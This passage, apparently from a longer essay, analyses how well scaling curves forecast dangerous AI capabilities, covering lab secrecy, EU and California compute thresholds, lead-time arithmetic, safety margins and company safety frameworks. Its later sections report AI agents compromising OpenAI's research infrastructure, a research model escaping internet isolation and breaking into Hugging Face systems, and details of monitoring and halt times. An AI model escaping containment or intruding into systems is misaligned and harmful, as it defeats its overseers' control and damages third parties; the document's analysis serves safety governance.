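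The estimates are least informative about the laboratories that disclose least. OpenAI's effect in the full sample is 0.81, equivalent to having about ten times as much compute, but its standard error is 0.69. If β is treated as exact, the 95% range for OpenAI's efficiency runs from one-fifth to about 550 times that of a small developer. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain.

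Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their comparison of Llama 2 with GPT-4.5 relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is probably too high. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a new pretraining run of even 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, compute still explains about 85% of the gain at the same β. The team also got similar results after removing the models with estimated compute.

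The study can't show whether a laboratory has found a method with a steeper scaling curve, because its formula uses the same slope for every developer. A steeper curve would be counted in the developer effect or the remainder, and the remainder accounts for 47% of the variation in scores. The study also excludes reasoning models. It therefore provides good evidence that efficiency varied within a mature paradigm, but little evidence about secret progress on a new one.

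### Laboratories that still publish

Epoch AI calls DeepSeek the main exception to the secrecy about reasoning training. DeepSeek's published GPU-hours support many of the outside estimates above. Its 2024 scaling study also covered performance, the division of compute and hyperparameter choice. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the study's two-stage method for their work on games.

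Zheng and colleagues' results are a good example of a forecast that outsiders can use. They published the constants for Starpilot, so anyone can calculate the forecast Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOP:

240.97 × 19 - 3186 ≈ 1392

However, the agents were small image-processing networks, and their largest runs used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute. The paper is useful evidence about the method but not about the curves for Google's language models.

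Khatri and colleagues, whose study took place largely at Meta, came closer to frontier practice. They tested their recipe against ones that DeepSeek, MiniMax and others had published. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, whereas xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, which can supply that much in half an hour. The gap is very large even though Khatri and colleagues used faster processors. Leading laboratories may also use recipes that behave differently, so outsiders can borrow the form of the curve from this study but should not rely on its constants.

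### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give the information to regulators on request. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. They do not have to publish the compute figure.

The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring developers to forecast danger. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They send these estimates to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. The code is voluntary, and developers can make the estimate without fitting a scaling curve.

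California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the law does not require them to disclose scaling curves or exact training compute.

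A 2023 US executive order required companies to tell the federal government about planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Compute thresholds work better for large language models than for an unfamiliar paradigm. Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI, about 2 × 10²² FLOP, is 500 times below the EU threshold and 5,000 times below California's. A developer could reach that scale without crossing either threshold, even if its small runs had already produced a worrying scaling curve.

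### Whether secrecy makes things safer

Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy. A good scaling curve can take hundreds of training runs, and a rival who reads it can use the result without repeating them. Even a chart without numbers can help competitors. OpenAI's o1 charts showed that reinforcement learning kept improving a language model over a hundredfold increase in compute, which was probably more useful to competitors than the missing labels would have been. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, though we can't tell how much the charts contributed.

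Safety is another argument for secrecy. If a new paradigm has a steep scaling curve, publishing it could attract money and researchers, and the paradigm could reach a dangerous scale sooner than forecast. Byrnes has published a lot about brain-like AI but withholds some details of how he expects it to work, for a similar reason. The argument is strongest when few people know about the paradigm and its small runs take little compute, and it weakens once several laboratories are scaling it up.

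Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Other researchers could correct Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute because OpenAI had published it. A laboratory can test a secret scaling curve on its own larger runs, but if the curve forecasts a dangerous capability, the test might cause the accident the forecast was meant to prevent.

Several laboratories may also take the same risk without knowing about each other's results. Suppose each has a 10% chance of badly underestimating how dangerous its next run will be, and their errors are independent. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%. If they shared data, laboratories could take warning from surprises in each other's small runs. Sharing would not remove the risk, however, and all five could still make the same mistake.

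Confidential reporting could avoid part of this conflict. A developer could keep its training recipe secret but give a regulator its measured points, in absolute units, and a dated forecast made before the large run. Regulators would need staff who could fit the curves themselves. They would also need to compare submissions from different laboratories, because some errors may not be visible in one developer's data alone.

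## How much lead time a forecast gives

The last premise of the optimistic argument is that a forecast leaves people time to act. How much time depends mainly on how far the paradigm is from dangerous scale and how quickly developers are increasing the compute they use.

### The calculation

Let C be the compute of the largest run when the paradigm first works, D the compute at which it would become dangerous, and g the factor by which the largest run grows each year. Developers then reach dangerous scale after log(D/C)/log(g) years. Researchers also need time to do the small runs, fit the curve and get the result to whoever has to act. If that takes d years,

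lead time = log(D/C) / log(g) - d

Suppose the largest run so far used 10²² FLOP and the system would become dangerous at 10²⁶. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, closing this gap takes about 6.6 years. If it grows tenfold every four months, it takes 16 months. A laboratory that already owns enough hardware can skip the intermediate sizes and close the gap in one run. With 100,000 processors, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 30% of that speed, that run would take about 39 days.

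| How the largest run grows | Months to 10²⁶ FLOP | Lead time inside the laboratory | Lead time for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 80 | 79 months | 67 months |
| Tenfold every four months | 16 | 15 months | 3 months |
| One jump on existing hardware | 1.3 | About 10 days | Minus 12 months |

The laboratory's lead time assumes that its own forecast takes a month. The public's lead time assumes a delay of 13 months, which is how long the first published scaling law for reasoning models took. In the last row, the public would get the forecast almost a year after the dangerous run had finished. Most past paradigms had longer delays, with a median of a little over three years. A delay that long would leave the public no lead time in the second row either.

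The growth rate usually matters more than the size of the gap. If dangerous scale were ten times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, the lead time would be 20 months longer at fourfold annual growth but only four months longer at the faster rate. The formula also applies only if runs have not yet reached dangerous scale. If Byrnes is right about how little compute brain-like AI needs, the first serious runs could already exceed it.

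### How quickly reasoning training grew

Reinforcement-learning compute for reasoning models grew at roughly the faster rate. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, relies on an OpenAI chart in which o3 has ten times as much of this compute as o1. OpenAI released o3 four months after the full version of o1, which implies thousandfold growth a year, and seven months after the preview version, which implies about 52-fold growth a year. In the invented example, the 52-fold rate would raise the public's lead time from 3 months to 15, so the estimate depends heavily on which o1 release counts as the start.

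Developers could scale up reasoning training this quickly because they had started by spending so little on it. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as a powerful new paradigm that was "early on the scaling curve", and wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to get huge gains. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a single model. With that budget, a laboratory could make a $100,000 reinforcement-learning run a hundred times larger before the run cost as much as pretraining.

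Epoch AI projected that reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs of any kind, perhaps within a year, and that its rapid growth would then slow to the overall rate of about fourfold a year. The fast rate therefore applies only if dangerous scale is not much larger than the largest existing runs. If it is 100 times larger, and the largest runs grow fourfold a year, reaching it takes about 3.3 years however quickly the new paradigm catches up.

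Reasoning training seems to have caught up at least as soon as Epoch AI expected. As Ord noted, an xAI chart suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues published their scaling law three months later. By the time outsiders had a tested curve, at least one developer had probably finished its period of fastest growth in reinforcement learning compute.

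Nobody has published the reinforcement-learning compute of the leading 2026 models, so the predicted slowdown is hard to check directly. Overall growth was close to the projection. Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though these figures include more than training. Growth in reinforcement learning must also have slowed wherever it had already reached half of all training compute, because its share could then at most double.

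Epoch AI also thought that progress in reasoning models might slow down at this point, but at Anthropic it seems to have sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an outside assessment by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A forecaster who expected capability growth to slow along with compute growth would have overestimated the lead time.

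### A new paradigm on old hardware

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people should not feel safe just because they think language models will need replacing. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* first estimates how long the wait for a replacement might be. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as long again. In the usual version, if the last comparable advance was a years ago, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

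a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it takes three years or less. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it takes about five years or less. These estimates are very rough. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as a comparable advance, the median wait falls to two years.

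Lead time starts only when someone has a usable forecast, so it does not include the wait for a paradigm to appear. But Alexander also argues that scaling up a new paradigm would not take long. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and developers spent most of those years scaling up. They would not have to repeat this for a paradigm invented in 2030, because any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

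A laboratory can easily move compute from one project to another, as OpenAI did in August 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new security restrictions on the company's Astra model. In the week after these restrictions, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease, so the total fell by only about 2%. However, the other models presumably ran on much the same software, while a new paradigm might need months of engineering before it could use so many processors.

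Existing hardware may also be unavailable or poorly suited to a new paradigm. Laboratories need much of it to serve their customers, and some paradigms, such as spiking networks, save energy mainly on specialized chips. A developer also needs enough confidence to risk a very expensive run. A good scaling curve could provide that confidence, so a forecast meant to give people warning of a paradigm could also lead a laboratory to scale it up sooner.

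Lead time depends largely on whether developers can add the new method to an existing base model. In the comments on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay, one reader argued that a continual learner has to be trained that way from the start, while another suspected that the obstacles were mostly practical and economic. If developers can add continual learning to a finished model, the scale-up could be as fast as it was for reasoning training. Otherwise, they will need a full pretraining run and probably several smaller ones to find stable settings.

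Alexander is probably right that the scale-up would be much shorter than it was for the transformer. If a leading laboratory takes a new paradigm seriously, fourfold annual growth is a poor guide until the paradigm's runs are as large as the largest existing ones.

### Whether the old trend continues

Alexander also argues that laboratories won't risk switching to a new paradigm while scaling up language models still works. If it stops working, he says, they will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about, and progress will then continue from where it stopped, at the same rate. If he is right, the best forecast would be to extend the current trend, even without any small runs of the new paradigm.

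Alexander's trend tracks performance over time rather than against resources, and it already includes several changes of method, so using it is not curve transfer. The trend could stay fairly steady even if each paradigm had a different scaling law.

Reasoning models are the best recent test, and progress was faster than the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI also found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have expected each year's progress to take nearly two years.

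The size and cause of the acceleration are in some doubt. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Language models were still improving when reasoning training arrived, so nobody has yet seen what happens after the kind of stall that Alexander describes.

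Alexander's claim also omits a reason to expect faster progress. Labs adopt a new paradigm because it promises better results than the old one, so the old trend is more likely to underestimate its speed than to overestimate it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o to a new method rather than to much more training compute. So old trends still help predict dates, but a cautious forecaster should treat them as a slow case. For example, a capability that the trend puts four years away would arrive in two if progress were twice as fast.

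### Falling costs

So far, dangerous scale has stayed fixed while developers catch up with it. In practice it falls as they find more efficient training methods. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of h each year, the time to dangerous scale becomes

log(D/C) / (log(g) + log(h))

The estimates Byrnes collected for language models imply that h is between about 2.8 and 4. With h = 3, the 6.6 years in the first row of the table shrink to 3.7. The 16 months in the second row shrink to about 14, so a 13-month delay leaves the public with less than one month of lead time.

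The best-known figures for falling costs measure the price of running AI systems rather than training them, so they do not belong in this formula. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of the fall may come from competition between companies, and a reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that some companies sell below cost.

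Running costs matter more after a dangerous system exists, because they affect how many people can use it. Suppose that a cyberattack takes $100,000 of AI computation when it first becomes possible. If the price fell at the average rate of 13-fold a year, the attack would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The cost of the attack could therefore fall by much more than 13-fold in the first year.

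Comparable systems also soon run on less hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics processor were a year or less behind the leading models. If this continues, people could run a comparable system at home about a year after a leading laboratory develops the first dangerous one. Governments could use that year to strengthen defenses, but by the end of it, controls on large data centers would no longer be enough.

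### AI systems that do research

AI systems could also speed up the search for better methods. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, studies how its researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but at 25% of tasks writing the code that runs and serves models. A new paradigm might need a lot of new code like this, so people could remain a bottleneck in its scale-up for some time.

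OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If work in the invented example began in December 2026, more than five of the 6.6 years would come after March 2028. A long forecast therefore has to allow for the pace of research changing partway through.

The strongest evidence that research has already sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate as a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and as 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

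Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster methods would have to improve to double the overall pace of AI progress. She treats a model's capability as depending on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If both normally contribute equally to progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times.

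Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate at which they find better methods is proportional to the square root of labor times the compute for experiments. Tripling that rate through labor alone takes nine times as much effective labor. Her range of 2 to 3 times the rate therefore requires about 4 to 9 times the labor, and she raises this to roughly 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

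Here is what doubling the overall pace would do to the invented example, with training compute growing fourfold a year:

| Progress in methods | Months to dangerous scale | Public lead time after a 13-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 67 |
| Threefold a year | 44 | 31 |
| Faster, so that the overall pace doubles | 22 | 9 |

The last row assumes that the acceleration starts at once and then stays constant. Cotra thinks it could compound, because better models would speed up research further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

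OpenAI's data offer some evidence against such a large speed-up. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off even though researchers were using far more AI. If compute limits experiments, as Cotra's model allows, adding AI labor will bring smaller and smaller gains. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark trends were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

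These objections weaken the case for a very short lead time, but they do not rule out METR's estimate. Agents can be much worse at real work than benchmarks imply and still save researchers a lot of time. All the evidence comes from improving familiar systems, and agents might help less with an unfamiliar paradigm, at least until researchers build the tools and tests for it.

### What could slow a scale-up

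A new paradigm may run short of data before it runs short of processors. Epoch AI warned that problems suitable for reasoning training are in limited supply, and that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied ones. A system that learns by acting would need environments to practice in, and building those could take longer than installing the hardware. In both cases g would be lower than an estimate based on available compute.

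Training systems can also fail or become unsafe. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service that provided its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI reports that reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. Such problems are hard to forecast from small runs because they may appear only when agents become capable enough to cause them.

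Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI's response included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Such a pause adds at most two weeks to the lead time, and may add less because the company can keep installing hardware and make a larger jump afterwards. Restricting a single model can have even less effect if its compute moves elsewhere, as most of Astra's did in August. A laboratory would gain much time against a dangerous paradigm only if it limited every project using that paradigm and its competitors did the same.

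## How large a safety margin the forecast errors require

In the lead-time formula, the dangerous scale is a known number, but forecasters can only estimate it. A developer who wants to stay below it needs a safety margin, a gap between the scale used and the scale forecast to be dangerous. If the forecast is D and the margin is a factor of k, the largest acceptable run is D/k. To choose k, the developer has to know how far off such forecasts tend to be, measured in compute, but most studies report errors in rating points, pass rates or loss.

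### From a missed score to an error in compute

The conversion is easiest for a log-linear curve. If performance rises by m points with each tenfold increase in compute, missing the forecast by e points is the same as being wrong about the compute by a factor of

10^(e/m)

Zheng and colleagues fitted slopes of 241 Elo points for Starpilot and 224 for Craftax. Their four tests convert as follows:

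| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Actual minus forecast Elo | Error in compute | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | -40.8 | 1.5 times | Safe |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | +44.5 | 1.6 times | Unsafe |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | -80.2 | 2.2 times | Safe |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | -80.9 | 2.3 times | Safe |

Suppose a Starpilot agent became dangerous at a rating of 1,392, the forecast for 10¹⁹ FLOP. The real agent reached only 1,312 at that scale, and at the fitted slope it would have needed about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to become dangerous. The warning would have come too early, which is a safe error. The Craftax error at 10¹⁸ FLOP is unsafe because the best agents reached a rating that the forecast line placed at 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer who considered that rating dangerous and kept every run just below 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP could have reached it anyway.

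Better tuning might also have made up part of the shortfall at 10¹⁹ FLOP without any more compute, because Zheng and colleagues trained only one model size there. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, where they tried several, the best size for Craftax beat the recommended one by 25 points, which is worth about 1.3 times as much compute. A curve can also bend upwards, as it did when transformers learned four-digit addition. A forecast from the earlier points would then be too low, which is the unsafe direction.

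For a loss that follows L = E + aC^(-b), a small fractional error e in the excess loss, L - E, corresponds to a factor of (1 + e)^(1/b) in compute. In an invented example, the loss is 2.0, the floor E is 1.7 and the exponent b is 0.1. An error of 0.2% in the loss, the size of Marin's, is then 1.3% of the excess loss and about 14% in compute. If the exponent were 0.05, the compute error would be about 30%. Forecasts of language-model loss therefore need a much smaller margin than the Elo forecasts, provided that loss is what matters.

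For the Elo forecasts, k can be roughly estimated by treating the two errors at 10¹⁹ FLOP as draws from a bell curve in the logarithm of compute, centered on zero. Their typical size is a factor of 2.2, so k has to be about 6 to leave a 1% chance that the next error exceeds the margin in the unsafe direction. But two results are far too few to establish the typical size of an error, and the standard correction for small samples raises k to about 260. With ten errors of the same typical size, k would be about 9, so publishing more out-of-sample tests would greatly reduce the margin needed.

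### Why forecasts near a ceiling are fragile

Khatri and colleagues put an error margin of 0.02 on A, the ceiling of their sigmoid for pass rates. That sounds small, but its effect on compute depends on how close the dangerous pass rate is to the ceiling. With R₀ = 0 and B = 1, the compute needed to reach a pass rate R is

C = C_mid × R/(A - R)

The table gives the GPU-hours needed when C_mid is 10,000.

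| Pass rate to reach | A = 0.61 | A = 0.59 | A = 0.57 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9,700 | 10,300 | 11,100 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 45,500 | 55,600 | 71,400 | 1.6 |
| 0.55 | 91,700 | 137,500 | 275,000 | 3.0 |
| 0.565 | 125,600 | 226,000 | 1,130,000 | 9.0 |

The compute needed to reach a pass rate R is inversely proportional to the gap A - R. If A is 0.59, the gap at a pass rate of 0.30 is about 0.3, and an error of 0.02 hardly changes it. At 0.55 the gap is only 0.04, so the same error could shrink it to 0.02 or widen it to 0.06, which is a threefold range in compute. A steeper curve narrows this range somewhat. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had a B of about 2 in one comparison, which would reduce the range to a factor of 1.7.

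The dangerous mistake is to underestimate the ceiling, A. A forecaster who put A at 0.54 would conclude that the system could never reach 0.55. If the true value were 0.56, which is within the error margin, the system would reach 0.55 at 550,000 GPU-hours. No finite safety margin can correct a forecast that the system will never reach a level, so a forecaster should also report the result for the highest plausible ceiling.

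### Errors that these figures leave out

All of these calculations assume that the forecaster has chosen the right kind of curve. With A at 0.59, the sigmoid above gives pass rates of 0.197, 0.295 and 0.393 at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours. A log-linear curve passes through the same three points, but it reaches 0.55 at about 60,000 GPU-hours, while the sigmoid reaches it at 137,500. The forecaster couldn't tell from these three measurements which curve is right, and the choice changes the estimated GPU-hours by a factor of 2.3.

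A new training recipe can cause a larger error. In the invented example, the ceiling is 0.52, so the forecast is that the model will never reach a pass rate of 0.55. If a new recipe raised the ceiling to 0.61, the forecast would be that the model reaches 0.55 after about 92,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues got a similar rise from higher numerical precision.

People can also get more out of a system after training ends. At the rate at which search substituted for training in the Hex experiments, 100 times as much search is equivalent to about 50 times as much training compute, far more than a sixfold margin would cover. Gains from better elicitation are harder to express as a multiple of training compute, because a gain as large as Schema's on ARC-AGI-3 may not correspond to any amount of training compute on the scaling curve.

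Finally, the metric may not track the capability that matters. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches kept improving on held-out problems from the training dataset while their scores on other benchmarks stagnated. A dangerous ability could also improve while the measured score stays flat.

These errors multiply. Suppose that a forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.2 in the unsafe direction, that a year of better methods cuts the compute needed to a third, and that users run the system with 15 times as much search as its developers tested. The safety margin would then have to be a factor of about 99. The errors are unlikely to all point in the same direction, but better methods and heavier use both increase the danger, so the errors would not cancel out on average.

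### Margins in the companies' safety frameworks

Some early safety frameworks included a margin in compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months, with a sixfold buffer. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level.

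The bell-curve estimate suggests a buffer of about sixfold for a 1% risk, but Anthropic could not show that it had one. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. A new paradigm could well make them necessary.

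The same entry reports that Anthropic finished its latest tests three days late and that some lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low and extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. Whether six months is short enough depends on how fast developers are scaling. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles between tests. At the 52-fold annual rate implied by the release dates of o1-preview and o3, reinforcement-learning compute would grow about sevenfold between tests, more than the old buffer.

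The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from July 2026 no longer specifies tests in advance. Anthropic says it cannot yet describe in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy relies on published Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each capability threshold.

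One of these thresholds is automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth a year. METR's confidence interval for the recent acceleration at Anthropic extends well above and below a doubling, so even a careful measurement may not show whether progress has doubled. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder precautions.

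OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, also uses capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical threshold it also requires safeguards during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before advising OpenAI's leaders on deployment.

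In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards. Testing a real model avoids extrapolation errors, but the warning may come only after the model exists.

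The model mainly responsible for a security breach in July was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. It got past the controls isolating it from the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. A limit based on size would have missed this model unless it also covered GPT-5.6 Sol.

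In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's changes since the breach. Models now go from research to employee use to public release, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that teams of OpenAI's models test the isolation by trying to escape.

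These measures provide a margin in time rather than compute. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but people first have to notice a problem and decide to act. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a research model gained limited internet access on September 20, monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. A response this slow might come too late for a system that can do serious damage in minutes.

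OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a long-term goal. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says that stronger evidence requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

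### Compute thresholds in law

Legal thresholds are usually fixed amounts of training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that such rules assume that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities. Under that assumption, regulators could watch a few companies with very large computing budgets and predict roughly what each new model would do. Reasoning models weaken the assumption because they gain ability from longer thinking, which uses compute after training, and from synthetic data from other models. Better algorithms can also improve a model without increasing its training compute.

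A compute threshold can miss a model like DeepSeek-R1, whose total training compute was only about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, even using Epoch AI's high estimate for reinforcement learning. The EU's rule counts all training compute, so it should include reinforcement learning, but a stage that adds 5% or even 20% to the total will rarely push a model over the threshold.

The EU threshold creates only a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the law's wording suggests, because regulators with limited staff need a way to decide which models to examine. He also points out that the law refers to models, while much of the risk may come from systems and agents built around them.

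Caputo wrote early in 2025, when many people thought pretraining was reaching its limits, but his argument applies even if pretraining continues to improve, because other routes to capability would still matter. He recommends more transparency, more capable regulators, and attention to other inputs such as data and inference compute. If too many companies reach the frontier for regulators to follow each one, they could track the main sources of progress instead. He acknowledges that this would fail if nobody could identify those sources in advance.

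Companies may need to use both kinds of threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

### Scaling in steps

A fixed compute threshold is useful because a regulator can check a planned run against it before training starts, but its safety margin shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a ninefold margin is gone in two years.

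Step-by-step scaling replaces one long extrapolation with several short ones. The developer forecasts the next run, trains the model, tests it, and refits the curve. They then continue only if the next run would be at least the full safety margin below the new estimate of dangerous scale.

Suppose that the largest run so far used 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate of dangerous scale is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the safety margin is sixfold. The developer can go up to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a tenfold step to 10²⁵ is acceptable. If that model performs as well as the curve predicted for three times the compute, the estimate of dangerous scale falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit falls to about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the developer has already passed. The model is still below the estimated dangerous scale, but the margin has shrunk from sixfold to about 3.3-fold. If the developer had gone straight to the original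 limit, the margin would now be about twofold.

Smaller steps catch errors sooner but take longer. For a scale-up from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, with an assumed two months to train, test and review each model:

| Size of each step | Runs | Compute for the earlier runs, relative to the last | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4 | 11% | 8 months |
| Fourfold | 7 | 33% | 14 months |
| Twofold | 14 | 100% | 28 months |

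Tenfold steps require only modest extra compute, and developers can sell access to some of the intermediate models. The delay matters more, because a laboratory with enough hardware could otherwise make the same jump in a single run of about 39 days.

Small steps do not remove every risk. If a curve bends as sharply as the one for four-digit addition, even a twofold step can change a capability unexpectedly. The tests after each step cover only the capabilities someone thought to measure, using the elicitation methods available at the time. A developer also can't check the final forecast, that a certain scale is dangerous, without reaching that scale.

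A developer who keeps to the margin also loses time. If scale grows fourfold a year, stopping at a sixth of the estimated dangerous scale means stopping about 15 months early. A 260-fold margin would mean stopping four years early. A competitor with a smaller margin could use that time to move ahead and might reach dangerous scale first.

This problem led Anthropic to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be less safe. Some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

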